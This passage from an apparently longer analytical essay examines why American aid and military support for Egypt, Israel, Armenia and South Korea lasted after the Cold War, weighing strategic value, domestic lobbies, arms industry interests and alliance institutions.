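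Inflation has reduced the value of Egypt's $1.3 billion grant. In 1987 dollars, it was worth about $860 million in 2000, $630 million in 2013 and roughly $450 million in 2026, about a third of the original value. That decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that the grant is a carefully calculated payment for Egypt's services, since the canal mattered much more in some years than in others. The grant looks more like a sum that nobody wanted to renegotiate.

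The most serious interruption came in 2013. In July the Egyptian army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, overthrew Mohamed Morsi, the country's first democratically elected president, and then killed many hundreds of his supporters in the streets. American law prohibits most aid to a government that takes power in a coup. The Obama administration avoided calling the takeover a coup, but it held back four F-16s and cancelled a joint exercise. In October it froze deliveries of major weapons and the transfer of funds until Egypt had an elected civilian government. It kept paying for training and spare parts, and for help with border security, counterterrorism and operations in the Sinai peninsula, which borders Israel.

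Obama lifted the freeze in March 2015, when Sisi was president, but changed the terms of the aid. Shimon Arad, a retired Israeli colonel, explains the new terms in *Israel and United States Military Assistance to Egypt*, published in 2018 by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. From the 2018 budget year, Egypt could spend new aid only on counterterrorism, border security, the Sinai, maritime security and the upkeep of weapons it already had. It also lost cash flow financing, which had let it order weapons on credit and pay for them out of later years' aid.

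The credit arrangement had probably helped to protect the aid, because once Egypt had ordered several years' worth of weapons, cutting the aid would have left American manufacturers with unpaid bills. Ending the arrangement therefore made the aid easier to cut, as well as less useful to Egypt.

Later disputes involved only part of the aid. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Biden administration and Congress withheld or redirected a total of $750 million from the 2020 to 2023 budgets, mostly because of Egypt's human rights record. That is about 14% of what Egypt would otherwise have received. In 2024, during the war in Gaza, while Egypt was mediating between Israel and Hamas, the administration released the full $1.3 billion.

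When Trump suspended foreign aid worldwide for 90 days in January 2025, he exempted military financing for Israel and Egypt (Sharp 2025, *Egypt*, an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's report). The 2026 budget then gave Egypt $1.375 billion, $75 million above the old baseline but far too little to make up for inflation.

The same budget makes $320 million of that sum conditional on human rights, but the secretary of state can waive the conditions if he or she considers the money important to national security. In September 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio used such a waiver to release $320 million from the previous year's budget. According to The Times of Israel's *US waives human right conditions for over $300M in military aid*, his memo cited Egypt's "helpful role" since the start of the war with Iran but did not explain the role.

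### How much difference does the money make?

A critic can accept that the canal and the peace treaty matter to Washington and still deny that the aid is worth paying, because its value depends on how much worse Egypt would behave without it. An essay in Foreign Policy argues that peace with Israel, access to Egyptian airspace and priority in the canal do not inherently depend on American weapons and training.

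An 1888 convention already obliges Egypt to keep the Suez Canal open to all countries' ships, including warships, and Egypt needs the fees. At most, then, the aid buys faster and more convenient passage. Egypt also has its own reasons for avoiding a war with Israel, which it would probably lose. Satloff and Clawson thought in the late 1990s that Egypt's army would do worse than it had in 1973.

The freeze of 2013–15 is the nearest thing to an experiment in withholding the aid. Egypt did not renounce the peace treaty, and American warships continued to use the canal. Its military cooperation with Israel in the Sinai became closer, because both were fighting the same Islamist groups there. This suggests that Washington could pay less and lose little, at least for a while. But the freeze was a mild test, because the parts of the aid most closely tied to American and Israeli security continued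 and Egypt had good reason to expect the rest to resume. Egypt might have responded differently to a permanent end to the aid.

The freeze did end Washington's dominance of the Egyptian arms market. The United States was Egypt's top supplier from 1980 to 2014, but Russia and France later overtook it, according to *The U.S.-Egypt Military Relationship* (Witty 2022). Arad lists over $8 billion in orders from France, including 24 Rafale fighters; more than $2 billion in submarines from Germany; and about $3 billion in MiG-29 fighters and air defences from Russia. Egypt paid for these partly with loans from Gulf states and credit from the sellers.

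Intrinsic value may not be the only reason Egypt has kept its aid. David Schenker, who ran Middle Eastern affairs at the State Department in Trump's first term, says the aid helps discourage Egypt from buying Russian and Chinese weapons (*As US winds down aid to Israel, funds for Egypt and Jordan*, The Times of Israel, November 2026). This is a form of denial value, with China alongside Russia as the rival. It cannot explain why the aid survived the 1990s, when neither country could compete for Egypt, but it may be part of why the aid survives now. In the same report, Yael Lempert, a former American ambassador to Jordan, doubts that Russia or China would match the $1.3 billion.

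Other critics argue that Egypt has more weapons than it needs. By 2014 it had received 221 F-16s worth $8 billion and more than a thousand Abrams tanks, nearly 200 of which had never been used. Shana Marshall, a scholar at George Washington University, said that Egypt could not need so many tanks "short of an alien invasion". American military advisers had been telling Egypt for years that it had enough F-16s and tanks.

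The purchases make more sense as a benefit to American industry, because all of Egypt's military aid goes to American contractors. *Should Washington Withhold Aid to Egypt?* describes how large firms such as General Dynamics, which assembles the Abrams in Ohio, join small suppliers, unions and local politicians to warn Congress that cuts would eliminate jobs. Egypt therefore benefits from an American lobby, though few of its members may care much about Egypt. That lobby can't be the whole reason for the aid, because Pakistan also had F-16s on order from an American manufacturer and still lost its aid.

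Witty takes a position between the critics and the defenders. He argues that the aid has supported core American interests, including the peace, but has largely failed whenever Washington used conditions or restrictions to seek political reform. He recommends treating it as an "operating expense". Foreign Policy calls the aid "an exercise in inertia". The evidence since 2013 seems to me to fit both descriptions. Egypt provides real services in return, but nobody has established that they cost $1.3 billion.

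### Does Egypt borrow its value from Israel?

Much of what Egypt offers is valuable to Washington only because Washington values Israel. In the invented example, a client has an intrinsic value of 3 and costs 2 to support. Suppose 2 of those 3 units come from keeping the peace with another client. If the patron stopped caring about the other client, the first would be worth only 1, less than the cost of supporting it, even if its behavior hadn't changed.

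The origin of the aid supports this view. Satloff and Clawson write that it began as a reward for making peace and was tied to the level of Israel's aid. The treaty does not oblige the United States to pay Egypt or Israel, but Washington set out its commitments to each in separate memoranda. Cuts that followed a 1998 agreement on Israel's aid later eliminated most of Egypt's economic aid. Jordan's aid rose sharply around the time it made its own peace with Israel in 1994, which also supports this view.

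Israel explains only part of why Egypt kept its aid. The Gulf War debt relief rewarded Egypt for helping to protect Saudi Arabia and free Kuwait, and the supply line to the Gulf would be useful whether or not Israel was at peace. Satloff and Clawson conclude that the relationship had acquired "importance of its own". Jordan also later became valuable in its own right, as a host for American troops and refugees from Syria. I suspect the canal and airspace alone would have justified a smaller programme in Egypt, though $1.3 billion a year seems a lot to pay for them.

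### Israeli lobbying for and against Egypt's aid

Israel has often defended Egypt's aid, as one would expect if the aid serves Israel. The Forward's *Threat To Cut U.S. Aid Opens Rift With Egypt* describes an unwritten understanding, dating from 1979, that Israel would help Egypt resist cuts. In July 2013, weeks after the coup, Senator Rand Paul proposed spending Egypt's military aid on American bridges instead. AIPAC, the best-known pro-Israel lobby, opposed him, and the Senate rejected the proposal by 86 votes to 13. The record of the next two years suggests that some Israelis were too pessimistic in fearing that Egypt kept to the treaty only for the money.

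The support has not been unconditional. In December 2007 Congress decided to withhold $100 million in aid unless Egypt reformed its courts and police and did more to stop arms smuggling into Gaza. Pro-Israel groups did not object, and Egypt's foreign minister accused them of trying to harm his country in Congress. The groups denied any part in the decision, and a Democratic congressional aide told The Forward he had felt no pressure from them. Graeme Bannerman, who had lobbied for Egypt, thought Congress would not have imposed the conditions if the groups had opposed them.

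The threat seems to have had some effect. Representative Steve Israel, who sat on the subcommittee that wrote the conditions, said Egypt began trying to close the smuggling tunnels as soon as the wording circulated. He had an interest in saying so, but a small, specific demand may have worked here where broader demands for democracy did not.

Israelis have also worried about the quality of the arms. Washington's policy is to keep Israel's weapons better than its neighbours'. Until January 2018, Egypt refused to sign an agreement protecting sensitive American communications equipment, so the United States sold it laser-guided bombs but not satellite-guided ones, which also work through cloud and smoke. When Egypt signed, Arad urged Israel to oppose the sale of satellite-guided weapons and the return of cash flow financing. He did not call for the aid to end, since on this view Egypt should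 ideally receive enough to stay friendly but not enough to become dangerous to Israel.

In November 2026 Trump said the United States would stop paying Israel by the end of the year, but *Senate includes Israel aid in funding bills despite Trump's call* (JNS) reported that a Senate committee soon afterwards proposed continuing the aid. Ending Israel's grants would remove one argument for Egypt's. The Congressional Research Service has warned that Arab governments at peace with Israel could then find their own grants harder to defend, according to *Trump says $4 billion in Israel aid is over* (Ayoub, 2026).

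Washington can stop paying Israel because Israel is rich and still want Israel to be at peace. Ofir Winter, an Israeli researcher quoted by The Times of Israel, argues that Israel would still have an interest in its neighbours receiving aid. If Israel's aid ended, Egypt's friends in Congress would have to make a separate case for Egypt's aid against opponents such as Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator who wants to cut it over human rights, according to The New Arab's *If Donald Trump cuts US aid to Israel, could Egypt be next?* An Egyptian official told The Times of Israel that Cairo had been worried about its own aid since early 2025, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, first talked of giving up Israel's.

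## How much of American support for Israel is owed to its lobby?

Israel has had better-organised supporters in American politics than any other client, so it should be the clearest example if domestic lobbies explain which clients kept their support. But Israel also had intelligence, weapons technology and a strong army to offer. Crediting the lobby therefore requires showing that the aid would not have continued for these reasons alone.

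### Israel's aid from 1990 to 2026

In the mid-1990s Israel received about $3 billion a year in American aid, $1.8 billion of it military and $1.2 billion economic, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *U.S.-Israeli Relations After the Cold War*. All of it came as grants. Israel got the money near the start of each fiscal year, while most recipients had to wait, and used much of the economic aid to pay off old American military loans.

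In 1996 Benjamin Netanyahu, in his first term as prime minister, told Congress that Israel would begin to do without economic aid. Two years later the American and Israeli governments agreed to cut economic aid by $120 million a year for ten years and raise military aid by $60 million a year. Aid over the decade totaled $26.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025). Two more ten-year agreements followed.

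| Agreement | Budget years | American pledge | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1999–2008 | $26.7 billion, of which $21.3 billion military | Economic aid falls to zero |
| 2007 | 2009–2018 | $30 billion, all military | Israel may spend up to 26.3% on its own industry |
| 2016 | 2019–2028 | $33 billion in military grants, $5 billion for missile defence | Israel loses the right to spend grants at home by 2028 |

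These agreements do not bind Congress, which votes on the money every year, but Congress has mostly kept to them and has added more in wartime. Israel got $12.5 billion in the 2024 budget, after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza.

Adjusted for inflation, Israel's regular military aid from the United States has hardly changed since the mid-1990s. The $3.8 billion it now gets in a normal year is worth about $1.75 billion in 1995 dollars, almost the same as its military aid then. The economic aid it also received at the time has ended. Israel's economy has meanwhile grown much larger, and American aid has fallen from about 3% of its output in the mid-1990s to well below 1% today.

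### Mearsheimer and Walt's argument

In *The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2006), John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt made the best-known case that domestic politics explains American support. Both are realists, who usually explain what states do by power and security, so their blaming an interest group was surprising. They published a shorter version in the London Review of Books that spring and a book in 2007.

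The case for the lobby's influence begins with the size of American support. Israel was receiving about a fifth of the American foreign aid budget, or roughly $500 for each Israeli, although it had become about as rich per head as South Korea or Spain. The United States had also vetoed 33 Security Council resolutions critical of Israel since 1982.

Mearsheimer and Walt accept that Israel may have been an asset during the Cold War, when it defeated Soviet clients and passed on intelligence about Soviet weapons, but they doubt that it has been useful enough since then to justify this level of support. In the Gulf War of 1991, the United States could not use Israeli bases without breaking up its coalition with Arab states, and it had to send Patriot missile batteries to Israel to keep it out of the fighting. Israel also stayed out when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Mearsheimer and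 Walt add that American support for Israel helps cause anti-American terrorism, so a shared fight against terrorists is a poor reason for giving it.

There might be a moral case for supporting Israel even if there isn't a strategic one. Mearsheimer and Walt think there is a strong moral case for Israel's existence, but they don't think its existence is in danger, and they argue that its treatment of the Palestinians gives it no special claim to aid. Many other democracies receive no comparable aid.

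Mearsheimer and Walt reject strategy and morality as explanations for American support and conclude that the lobby must be the reason. They define it as a "loose coalition of individuals and organizations" that tries to make American policy more favourable to Israel. AIPAC is its main organisation in Congress. The coalition also includes evangelical Christians, but not the many American Jews who disagree with its positions or don't much care. Mearsheimer and Walt say that it is not a conspiracy and works like the farm lobby or the gun lobby. Its supporters care intensely about one issue and most voters do not, so a politician loses less by pleasing the supporters.

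Showing that American support for Israel did not serve American interests doesn't establish that the lobby caused it. Presidents and members of Congress may have sincerely but mistakenly believed that Israel was useful to the United States.

Most of the essay, however, describes the lobby and how it works, and some of that evidence is more direct. Mearsheimer and Walt cite a 1997 survey in which members of Congress and their staff ranked AIPAC as the second most powerful lobby in Washington. They also describe how AIPAC helped defeat Senator Charles Percy of Illinois in 1984. Percy lost by less than two percentage points, and there were other issues in the race, so AIPAC may not have decided it. His defeat could still influence other senators if they believed AIPAC had caused it.

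I think the best evidence of the lobby's influence is Israel's wealth, which Mearsheimer and Walt mention only in passing. South Korea was at least as exposed to attack, but its American military grants had ended by the late 1980s as it grew richer. Israel was still getting grants almost forty years later. Strategic value can explain why Washington would want to arm and protect a rich client, but not why the client shouldn't pay for the weapons.

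### Was Israel still worth supporting?

*The Israel Lobby in Perspective* (2007), published by MERIP, a research group itself very critical of American policy in the Middle East, counters that aid took off under Richard Nixon for Cold War reasons, after Israel had beaten two Soviet clients in 1967. It argues that the lobby's major institutions arose only in the 1980s, to defend an alliance that already existed. The paper is right about the alliance's origins but makes the lobby sound younger than it was. In 1975, when President Gerald Ford was reconsidering American policy in the region, 76 senators signed a letter that AIPAC had promoted, urging him to support Israel.

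MERIP concedes that the lobby has arguably been necessary to keep the US-Israeli relationship intact since the Cold War ended. It mainly disagrees with Mearsheimer and Walt's belief that American policy would be more moderate without the lobby, since Washington also had its own reasons for wanting to dominate the Persian Gulf.

Other writers think Israel remained useful to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Explaining the United States-Israel Relationship*, a thesis at the US Navy's postgraduate school, Waxer (2013) concludes that supporting Israel helps preserve stability and access to oil. Waxer also lists cooperation on intelligence and defence technology as a benefit. MERIP, too, thinks Israel's Arabic-speaking intelligence officers are nearly irreplaceable for the United States, which has few of its own. The US Army has bought two batteries of Iron Dome, the Israeli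 system that shoots down short-range rockets, and the United States leased them back to Israel after the 2023 attack.

These benefits are real, but like Egypt's, they don't obviously depend on the grants. Israel would still have reasons to share intelligence about common enemies and sell missile defences to the US Army if it paid for its own F-35s.

The war with Iran has weakened one part of Mearsheimer and Walt's case. They argued in 2006 that Israel was of little use against hostile states in the region because it could not take part in the fighting. In February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran together. But some of President Donald Trump's supporters accuse Israel of misleading him into thinking that Iran would be easy to defeat. If they are right, Israel was a capable partner in a war that the United States might otherwise have avoided. The war will probably not settle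 the disagreement over Israel's value.

### When presidents said no

Critics of the lobby explanation also point to times when Israel's supporters lost. In 1981 the Senate narrowly let Ronald Reagan sell AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, despite a major campaign by AIPAC. In 2015 Barack Obama got his nuclear agreement with Iran past Congress, although Netanyahu spoke against it there.

The most useful case came just as the Cold War was ending, when Israel asked the United States to guarantee $10 billion of loans to help settle Soviet Jews. More than 300,000 of them moved to Israel in 1990 and 1991. The American government would repay the lenders if Israel couldn't, so Israel would pay less interest. The expected cost to the American budget was a small fraction of the $10 billion.

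In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush asked Congress to wait 120 days before considering loan guarantees for Israel. He was trying to bring Israel and its Arab neighbours to a peace conference in Madrid, and he did not want to appear to be paying for Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. About a thousand supporters of Israel came to the Capitol to lobby against the delay. Bush complained to reporters that he was "one lonely little guy" on the other side, but Congress agreed to the delay.

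The conference met that October. In early 1992 the administration offered the guarantees if Israel stopped building settlements. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, and in June he lost an election to Yitzhak Rabin, who promised to limit new settlement building. Bush agreed to the guarantees in August, and Congress approved them in October. The United States could reduce the guarantees by the amount Israel spent on settlements, and the reductions eventually came to less than a tenth of the total.

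Bush withheld the loan guarantees for almost a year, so the lobby clearly had no veto. But his position was unusually strong, because he had just won the Gulf War and most of the public seemed to agree with him. It's hard to say why he gave way when he did, since Rabin had offered him some of what he wanted and Bush was also three months from an election that he was losing. He lost that election mainly because of the economy.

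Israel's regular aid of about $3 billion a year kept arriving throughout the dispute. Aid also continued in 1981 and 2015, and in 2016 Obama signed the largest military aid pledge the United States had made to any country. Israel's supporters have lost some big arguments about American policy in the Middle East, but for decades they did not lose one about whether to give Israel aid.

The lobby's defeats sometimes brought Israel more support. In 1992 the United States agreed to sell F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia and gave Israel Apache and Black Hawk helicopters to make up for it. The Congressional Research Service lists similar deals in 2007, 2010 and 2013. In 2008 Congress required by law that American arms sales in the region not erode Israel's lead in weapons.

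A likely reason for this pattern is that presidents have more power than Congress over diplomacy and arms sales, while Congress decides the aid budget. The aid was also cheap, at around 0.2% of federal spending in the mid-1990s, and is now less than 0.1%. A president already fighting Israel's supporters over something important had little reason to start a second fight over so little money.

The lobby could not get any sum it liked, however. Israel reportedly wanted as much as $45 billion in the 2016 agreement and got $38 billion. Daniel Shapiro, the American ambassador at the time, explained that Israel already received about 40% of the worldwide Foreign Military Financing budget, and that a much larger share would have meant deep cuts for Egypt and Jordan. Both governments also promised in the agreement not to seek changes to the level of the grants. The administration presumably wanted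 that promise because Israel could otherwise have asked Congress for the rest.

### Armenia's aid

Israel has a strong lobby and a strong army, so we can't fully separate their effects on American support by studying Israel alone. Armenia is a useful comparison because it had an effective lobby but little that Washington needed.

Armenia became independent when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It had no oil, was fighting Azerbaijan over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and relied on Russia for its defence. But the United States had perhaps a million Armenian Americans, many of them in California, and they had influential friends in Congress. One was Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, who credited an Armenian American surgeon with his physical recovery after the Second World War.

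In the late 1990s Armenia received around $90 million a year in American aid, or $25 to $30 per person. That was roughly what Egypt received per person, and nearly 200 times what Pakistan received per person in 2000. Israel received about $500 per person.

Azerbaijan is the more telling case. It had oil, more than twice as many people as Armenia and a border with Iran, which made it the more attractive client on strategic grounds. But in 1992 Congress barred most direct American aid to its government until it ended its blockade of Armenia. Armenian American groups had campaigned for the ban, and the Clinton administration and the oil companies later tried and failed to have it repealed. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States wanted to fly over Azerbaijan on the way to Afghanistan. Congress then let the president waive the ban, which he did from early 2002.

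Armenia would probably have received generous American aid even without its lobby. An earthquake in 1988 had killed at least 25,000 people, the blockade left the country short of fuel and food, and its government took up market reforms early. Small countries also tend to get more aid per head than large ones. Neighbouring Georgia was also among the largest recipients per head in the former Soviet Union, and it had no comparable diaspora in the United States, though it did have a route for oil pipelines that avoided both Russia and Iran. The Armenian lobby's clearest achievement was to keep aid away from Azerbaijan.

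If this case is typical, a lobby can sustain a policy for about ten years against a moderate strategic interest, but gives way quickly once that interest becomes urgent. Israel's supporters have had a much easier task, because no urgent American interest has ever required cutting Israel's aid.

### The arms makers

American arms makers also have an interest in the aid. Their stake has grown since 2016, because Israel has been losing the right to spend part of its grants at home. In 2025 it could spend $450 million, about 14% of the total, on its own industry, but from 2028 all $3.3 billion must go to companies based in the United States.

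Israeli arms companies responded by opening American subsidiaries or merging with American firms, so they could still be paid from the grants. This has given more members of Congress a reason to care about the grants. In April 2025 Rafael, the state-owned company that developed Iron Dome, announced it would build a missile with General Atomics in Tupelo, Mississippi. Tupelo is the home of Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee.

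A senior Israeli official told the news site ynet that when Netanyahu said he wanted the grants to end, some senators asked Israeli officials whether they had gone mad, because cuts would hurt industry in the senators' states. The official had an interest in presenting the aid as good for Americans, but the claim is believable.

The arms industry's influence better explains why the aid is hard to cut than why Israel gets it. The manufacturers would be just as happy if Congress spent the $3.3 billion on weapons for American forces, which already buy far more from them than Israel does. They may not lose many sales if the grants stop. A Finance Ministry official told an Israeli parliamentary committee that Israel is already committed to buying more than $31 billion of American weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Finance Ministry members warn Israel committed to buy $31b. in weapons*.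 That is more than nine years of grants, and without them Israel would have to pay for the weapons itself.

The manufacturers have more to fear in the longer run, because Israel has to spend the grants in America but can spend its own money anywhere. In June 2026 Netanyahu said that Israel must "break free from dependency" and build its own arms industry, according to ABP Live's *Trump To End $4 Billion Annual US Military Aid To Israel* (2026).

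### Trump's announcement in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, Trump said on Fox News that the United States would stop paying Israel by the end of the year. He said that he and Netanyahu had agreed on this months earlier and that Israel no longer needed the money. He also called the aid a "bad talking point" that left-wing Democrats were using against Republicans, naming Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. AsiaOne's *As Americans vote, Trump says US will stop US$4b in aid* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that he did not explain how he would stop payments under an agreement that runs until September 2028.

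El-Sayed won, and the Democrats took both houses of Congress. Israel's negotiators had not known about an end to the aid that year. A senior Israeli official told ynet that Trump had spoken for domestic political reasons and without understanding the details of the talks. Three days later Netanyahu's office endorsed the change anyway, as a move "from aid to partnership" (JNS's *Israel touts shift in US ties ‘from aid to partnership’* (2026)).

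The two governments were negotiating a much more gradual end to the grants. According to ynet, Israel would continue to receive $3.3 billion a year until 2028 under the present agreement and then for five more years, after which the grants would end. The yearly amount would stay the same, although several headlines said that the aid would be halved. The total would fall from $33 billion to $16.5 billion because the new agreement would last five years instead of ten. The $500 million a year for joint missile defence would rise, but the two sides had not settled on a figure.

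The governments wanted to finish the agreement before the new Congress met in January, but as of late November they had not announced a signed one. On 24 November the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, said he was "not certain" that the aid would stop that year, because Congress had already allocated the money. He said officials had been working on a new agreement for months, but did not say whether the talks had continued since Trump's announcement (The Straits Times' *US envoy ‘not certain’ military aid to Israel will end this year* (2026), also from Reuters). Congress could refuse the money in any year, even with a signed agreement.

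Public opinion had changed sharply by then, mostly because of the war in Gaza. In a Quinnipiac University poll in June 2026, 48% of voters said the United States was too supportive of Israel, up from 16% in 2017. Among Democrats, the figure rose from 20% to 66%. The Pulse of NH's *Trump says $4 billion in Israel military aid will end this year* (2026) reports an October poll for ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 58% of Americans wanted to reduce or end military support for Israel. IBTimes UK's *Israel Races To Secure $16.5 Billion Before Democratic Congress Takes Office* (2026) quotes an interview in which Trump blamed the Republican losses partly on a "great dislike" for Israel.

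### How long does a lobby's protection last?

In Mearsheimer and Walt's account, the lobby works because a small group that cares intensely can get its way while everyone else is indifferent. If so, it should stop working once millions of voters care about the other side, because politicians who support the aid then risk losing votes. Voters seem to have shifted in this way between 2023 and 2026.

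AIPAC began to spend directly on election campaigns in 2022, and it and its affiliated fund spent around $100 million in the 2024 elections. Aid to Israel still became more controversial, which suggests that it had depended in good part on Israel's popularity and not just on the lobby's organisation and money. MERIP similarly warned in 2007 that public sympathy and the lobby's efforts were perhaps impossible to separate.

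It is too early to say that the lobby has lost. In the spring of 2025 only 15 senators voted to block arms sales to Israel, and in 2026 Congress was still including billions of dollars for Israel in its bills for the next budget year. The proposed agreement would continue the grants until 2033, more than forty years after the Soviet Union broke up.

Israel is also a poor example of a client that its patron has simply dropped, because it has taken part in the phase-out itself. Netanyahu said in May 2026 that he wanted to reduce American financial support to zero, and that he expected this to take about ten years (Cook (2026), in *Donald Trump announces end to Israel payments as Americans head to polls*). Both he and Trump have said that Israel is now rich enough to pay for its own weapons. That is true, but it doesn't explain the timing of the phase-out, since Israel was already as rich as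 Spain in 2006, when nobody in power proposed ending the grants.

Analysts quoted by Reuters think Netanyahu wanted to pre-empt growing American criticism. If so, the lobby was already losing its ability to protect the grants, and Israel chose to give them up on good terms before Congress could take them away.

Israel may also want more freedom from American interference. In 2024 the Biden administration held back a shipment of heavy bombs because of how Israel was fighting in Gaza, and Israel then began to make such bombs itself. Aid gives the patron leverage, and a client that can afford to pay for its weapons may decide that the money is no longer worth the interference. But paying would not remove this leverage entirely, because the United States could have withheld the bombs from a paying customer too, and Israel has no other source for aircraft like the F-35.

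The proposal resembles the deal of 1998, when Israel gave up one kind of aid and got more of another. Money for joint missile defence comes out of the Pentagon's budget and pays for weapons that American forces can use, so it is easier to justify than a grant to a rich country. By the rule used for the ten clients above, Israel would count as keeping partial support after 2033, because its main kind of support in 1988 would have ended but it would still get missile defence money and have access to American arms.

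Even that may depend on who governs Israel. Netanyahu lost his majority in October 2026 and was still in office as a caretaker in late November. According to ynet, people in the Democratic Party warned that Israel would get no aid if he stayed, and that new leaders would find it much easier to win over Congress.

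## Did its alliance's institutions keep American troops in South Korea?

By 1988 South Korea no longer received American grants, and it had no lobby in Washington comparable to Israel's. It did have a defence treaty with the United States, about 44,000 American troops and an unusually close military partnership. Since 1978 an American general has led the Combined Forces Command, with a South Korean general as deputy and staff officers from both countries. In a war, the command would direct most of South Korea's forces as well as the American ones.

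American troops may have stayed in South Korea because the alliance's institutions were harder to take apart than to keep running. A simpler explanation is that the troops were there to stop the North Korean army, which still existed after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Why an alliance might outlive its reason

*Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (Walt, 1997) lists the forces that end alliances. The most important is a change in the threat, either because the enemy has become weaker or less hostile or because an ally can now cope alone. Allies may also stop believing that their partners can or will help them. Domestic politics may also end an alliance, through a revolution or through politicians who gain by attacking it. Walt's examples include the American withdrawal from Subic Bay in the Philippines, although the treaty between the two countries outlived the bases.

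By 1991 the US–South Korean alliance looked vulnerable on this reasoning. The Soviet Union was gone, and South Korea had about twice North Korea's population and a far larger economy.

Walt also lists what can preserve an alliance after its original purpose fades. A dominant member may be willing to bear most of the cost, or may fear that leaving one ally would alarm the others. Interest groups may defend the alliance, or its members may have come to share values or even an identity. Institutions help by creating a body of officers and officials whose careers depend on the alliance, and capabilities that cost less to maintain than to build again.

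The client from the invented example whose intrinsic value is 1 and whose support costs 2 can illustrate the second of these. If those are yearly figures, a patron that leaves saves 1 a year, or 5 over five years. Suppose rebuilding the bases and commands would cost 12 if a new threat appeared. If the chance of needing them within five years is one in two, the expected cost of rebuilding is 6, more than the saving, so the patron should stay. If the chance is one in four, the expected cost is 3, and it should leave. Institutions can therefore protect a client that isn't currently worth its support, but only while the patron thinks it may need those institutions again.

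The argument that institutions are easier to keep than to replace does not explain which ones will last, as Wallander (2000) points out in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*. The Warsaw Pact also had a joint command, but it dissolved in 1991. Wallander argues that whether an alliance's institutions last depends on what its assets can be used for. A specific asset suits one partner, place or purpose, while a general asset suits many. Naval bases in the western Pacific are fairly specific, so after the Cold War they were worth keeping only if they helped with a new problem, such as China. An aircraft carrier is more general because it can sail wherever it is needed.

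Her main case is NATO. Besides its defences against the Soviet Union, it had procedures for sharing information, making joint decisions and reassuring members about one another. She argues that these procedures were still useful without a Soviet threat, so members adapted the alliance instead of disbanding it.

A simpler possibility is that the people who run an alliance keep it going for their own sake. McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, accepts that organisations tend to work for their own survival, but notes that NATO lasts only as long as its members want it to. He puts more weight on the members' wider relationship, which covers many issues besides defence. Duffield (2012), in *Alliances*, agrees that the staff had limited influence. He finds little evidence that NATO's more than 5,000 civilian employees swayed the governments' main decisions about its future.

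### What ties the two militaries together

South Korea's alliance has both specific and general assets. The joint war plans, the combined command and the American army units are mostly specific to a war with North Korea. The American air bases at Osan and Kunsan are more general, because aircraft based there could also reach the Chinese coast.

Decades of working together have made it harder for the two militaries to separate. South Korea's air force flies mostly American fighters, which need American parts and software. Korean soldiers have served in American units since 1950, and generations of Korean officers have trained with American methods.

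But a break would disrupt South Korea much more than the United States, which could send its troops home and equip its own forces as before. Shared equipment and habits therefore help explain why Seoul wanted the Americans to stay, but are a weaker explanation of why Washington agreed.

### Do closely tied alliances last longer?

Most of the writing on institutions and alliances is about NATO, which is unusual. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) instead follows 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 up to 2001. Of these, 105 ended when a member broke or renounced the agreement, and 75 when the members replaced it with one that had different obligations. Another 47 ran their course, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were still in force or had been renewed on the same basic terms.

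They used a model of the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h(t) is the risk that an alliance which has lasted until time t ends at that point, h₀(t) is the baseline risk, and the x's describe the alliance and its members. A coefficient b of 0.485, for example, multiplies the risk by exp(0.485), or 1.62. They estimated the model separately for alliances that ended in violation and in renegotiation. The percentages below follow from their coefficients.

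| Feature | Change in risk of violation | Change in risk of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| External threat has fallen by over 30% | +37% (not significant) | +67% (weakly significant) |
| Each member that is a democracy | −55% | −12% (not significant) |
| One major power and one minor power | −59% | −46% |
| Agreement also covers non-military matters | −62% | +50% (not significant) |
| Each step up in required peacetime military coordination | +102% | +20% (not significant) |

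When violation and renegotiation are combined, a fall in the threat raised the risk of an early end by 62%, as Walt would expect. But the result depends on the 30% threshold that Leeds and Savun chose. At other thresholds, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

The last row contradicts the institutional explanation. Leeds and Savun expected joint commands and bases to make governments less likely to violate an alliance, but found the opposite. They suggest that some ambitious agreements collapse early in disputes over how to carry them out, as a 1980 plan to merge the Syrian and Libyan armed forces did. Governments that distrust each other may also be the ones that insist on detailed commitments, in which case the commitments would not have caused the violations.

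The finding weakens the Korean case less than it appears to, because the study measured coordination from the text of each agreement. The United States and South Korea signed a short treaty in 1953 and set up their combined command 25 years later. Duffield notes that the available data omit institutions that develop after an agreement is signed, which are the ones that matter most here.

He also reports figures more favourable to institutions. Defensive alliances formed between 1815 and 1865 lasted 8.7 years on average, while those formed between 1945 and 1995 lasted 17.7 years, even though many of the later ones had not yet ended. Of the 28 agreements that provided for an integrated command, 21 date from after the Second World War. But the postwar period also had nuclear weapons and a long, stable rivalry between two superpowers, and either could have kept alliances together.

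### The withdrawal that stopped after one phase

In 1989 Congress ordered the Pentagon to justify its forces in East Asia. The resulting review, the East Asia Strategy Initiative, planned early cuts of 10 to 12%. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the review would cite lower Soviet military activity and the booming economies of South Korea and Japan. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney visited Seoul in February 1990, he said South Korea would take the lead in its own defence and the United States would play "more of a supportive role" (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

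In April 1990, the Bush Administration's *A Strategic Framework for the Asian Pacific Rim* set out a plan to reduce the 135,000 American troops in the region in three phases over ten years, with a review after each. In the first phase, 14,000 to 15,000 would leave. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Announces Plans to Pull 15,000 Troops Out of Asia*, these would include 7,000 of the 44,400 in South Korea, whose own forces were to take over the leading role by the end of the century.

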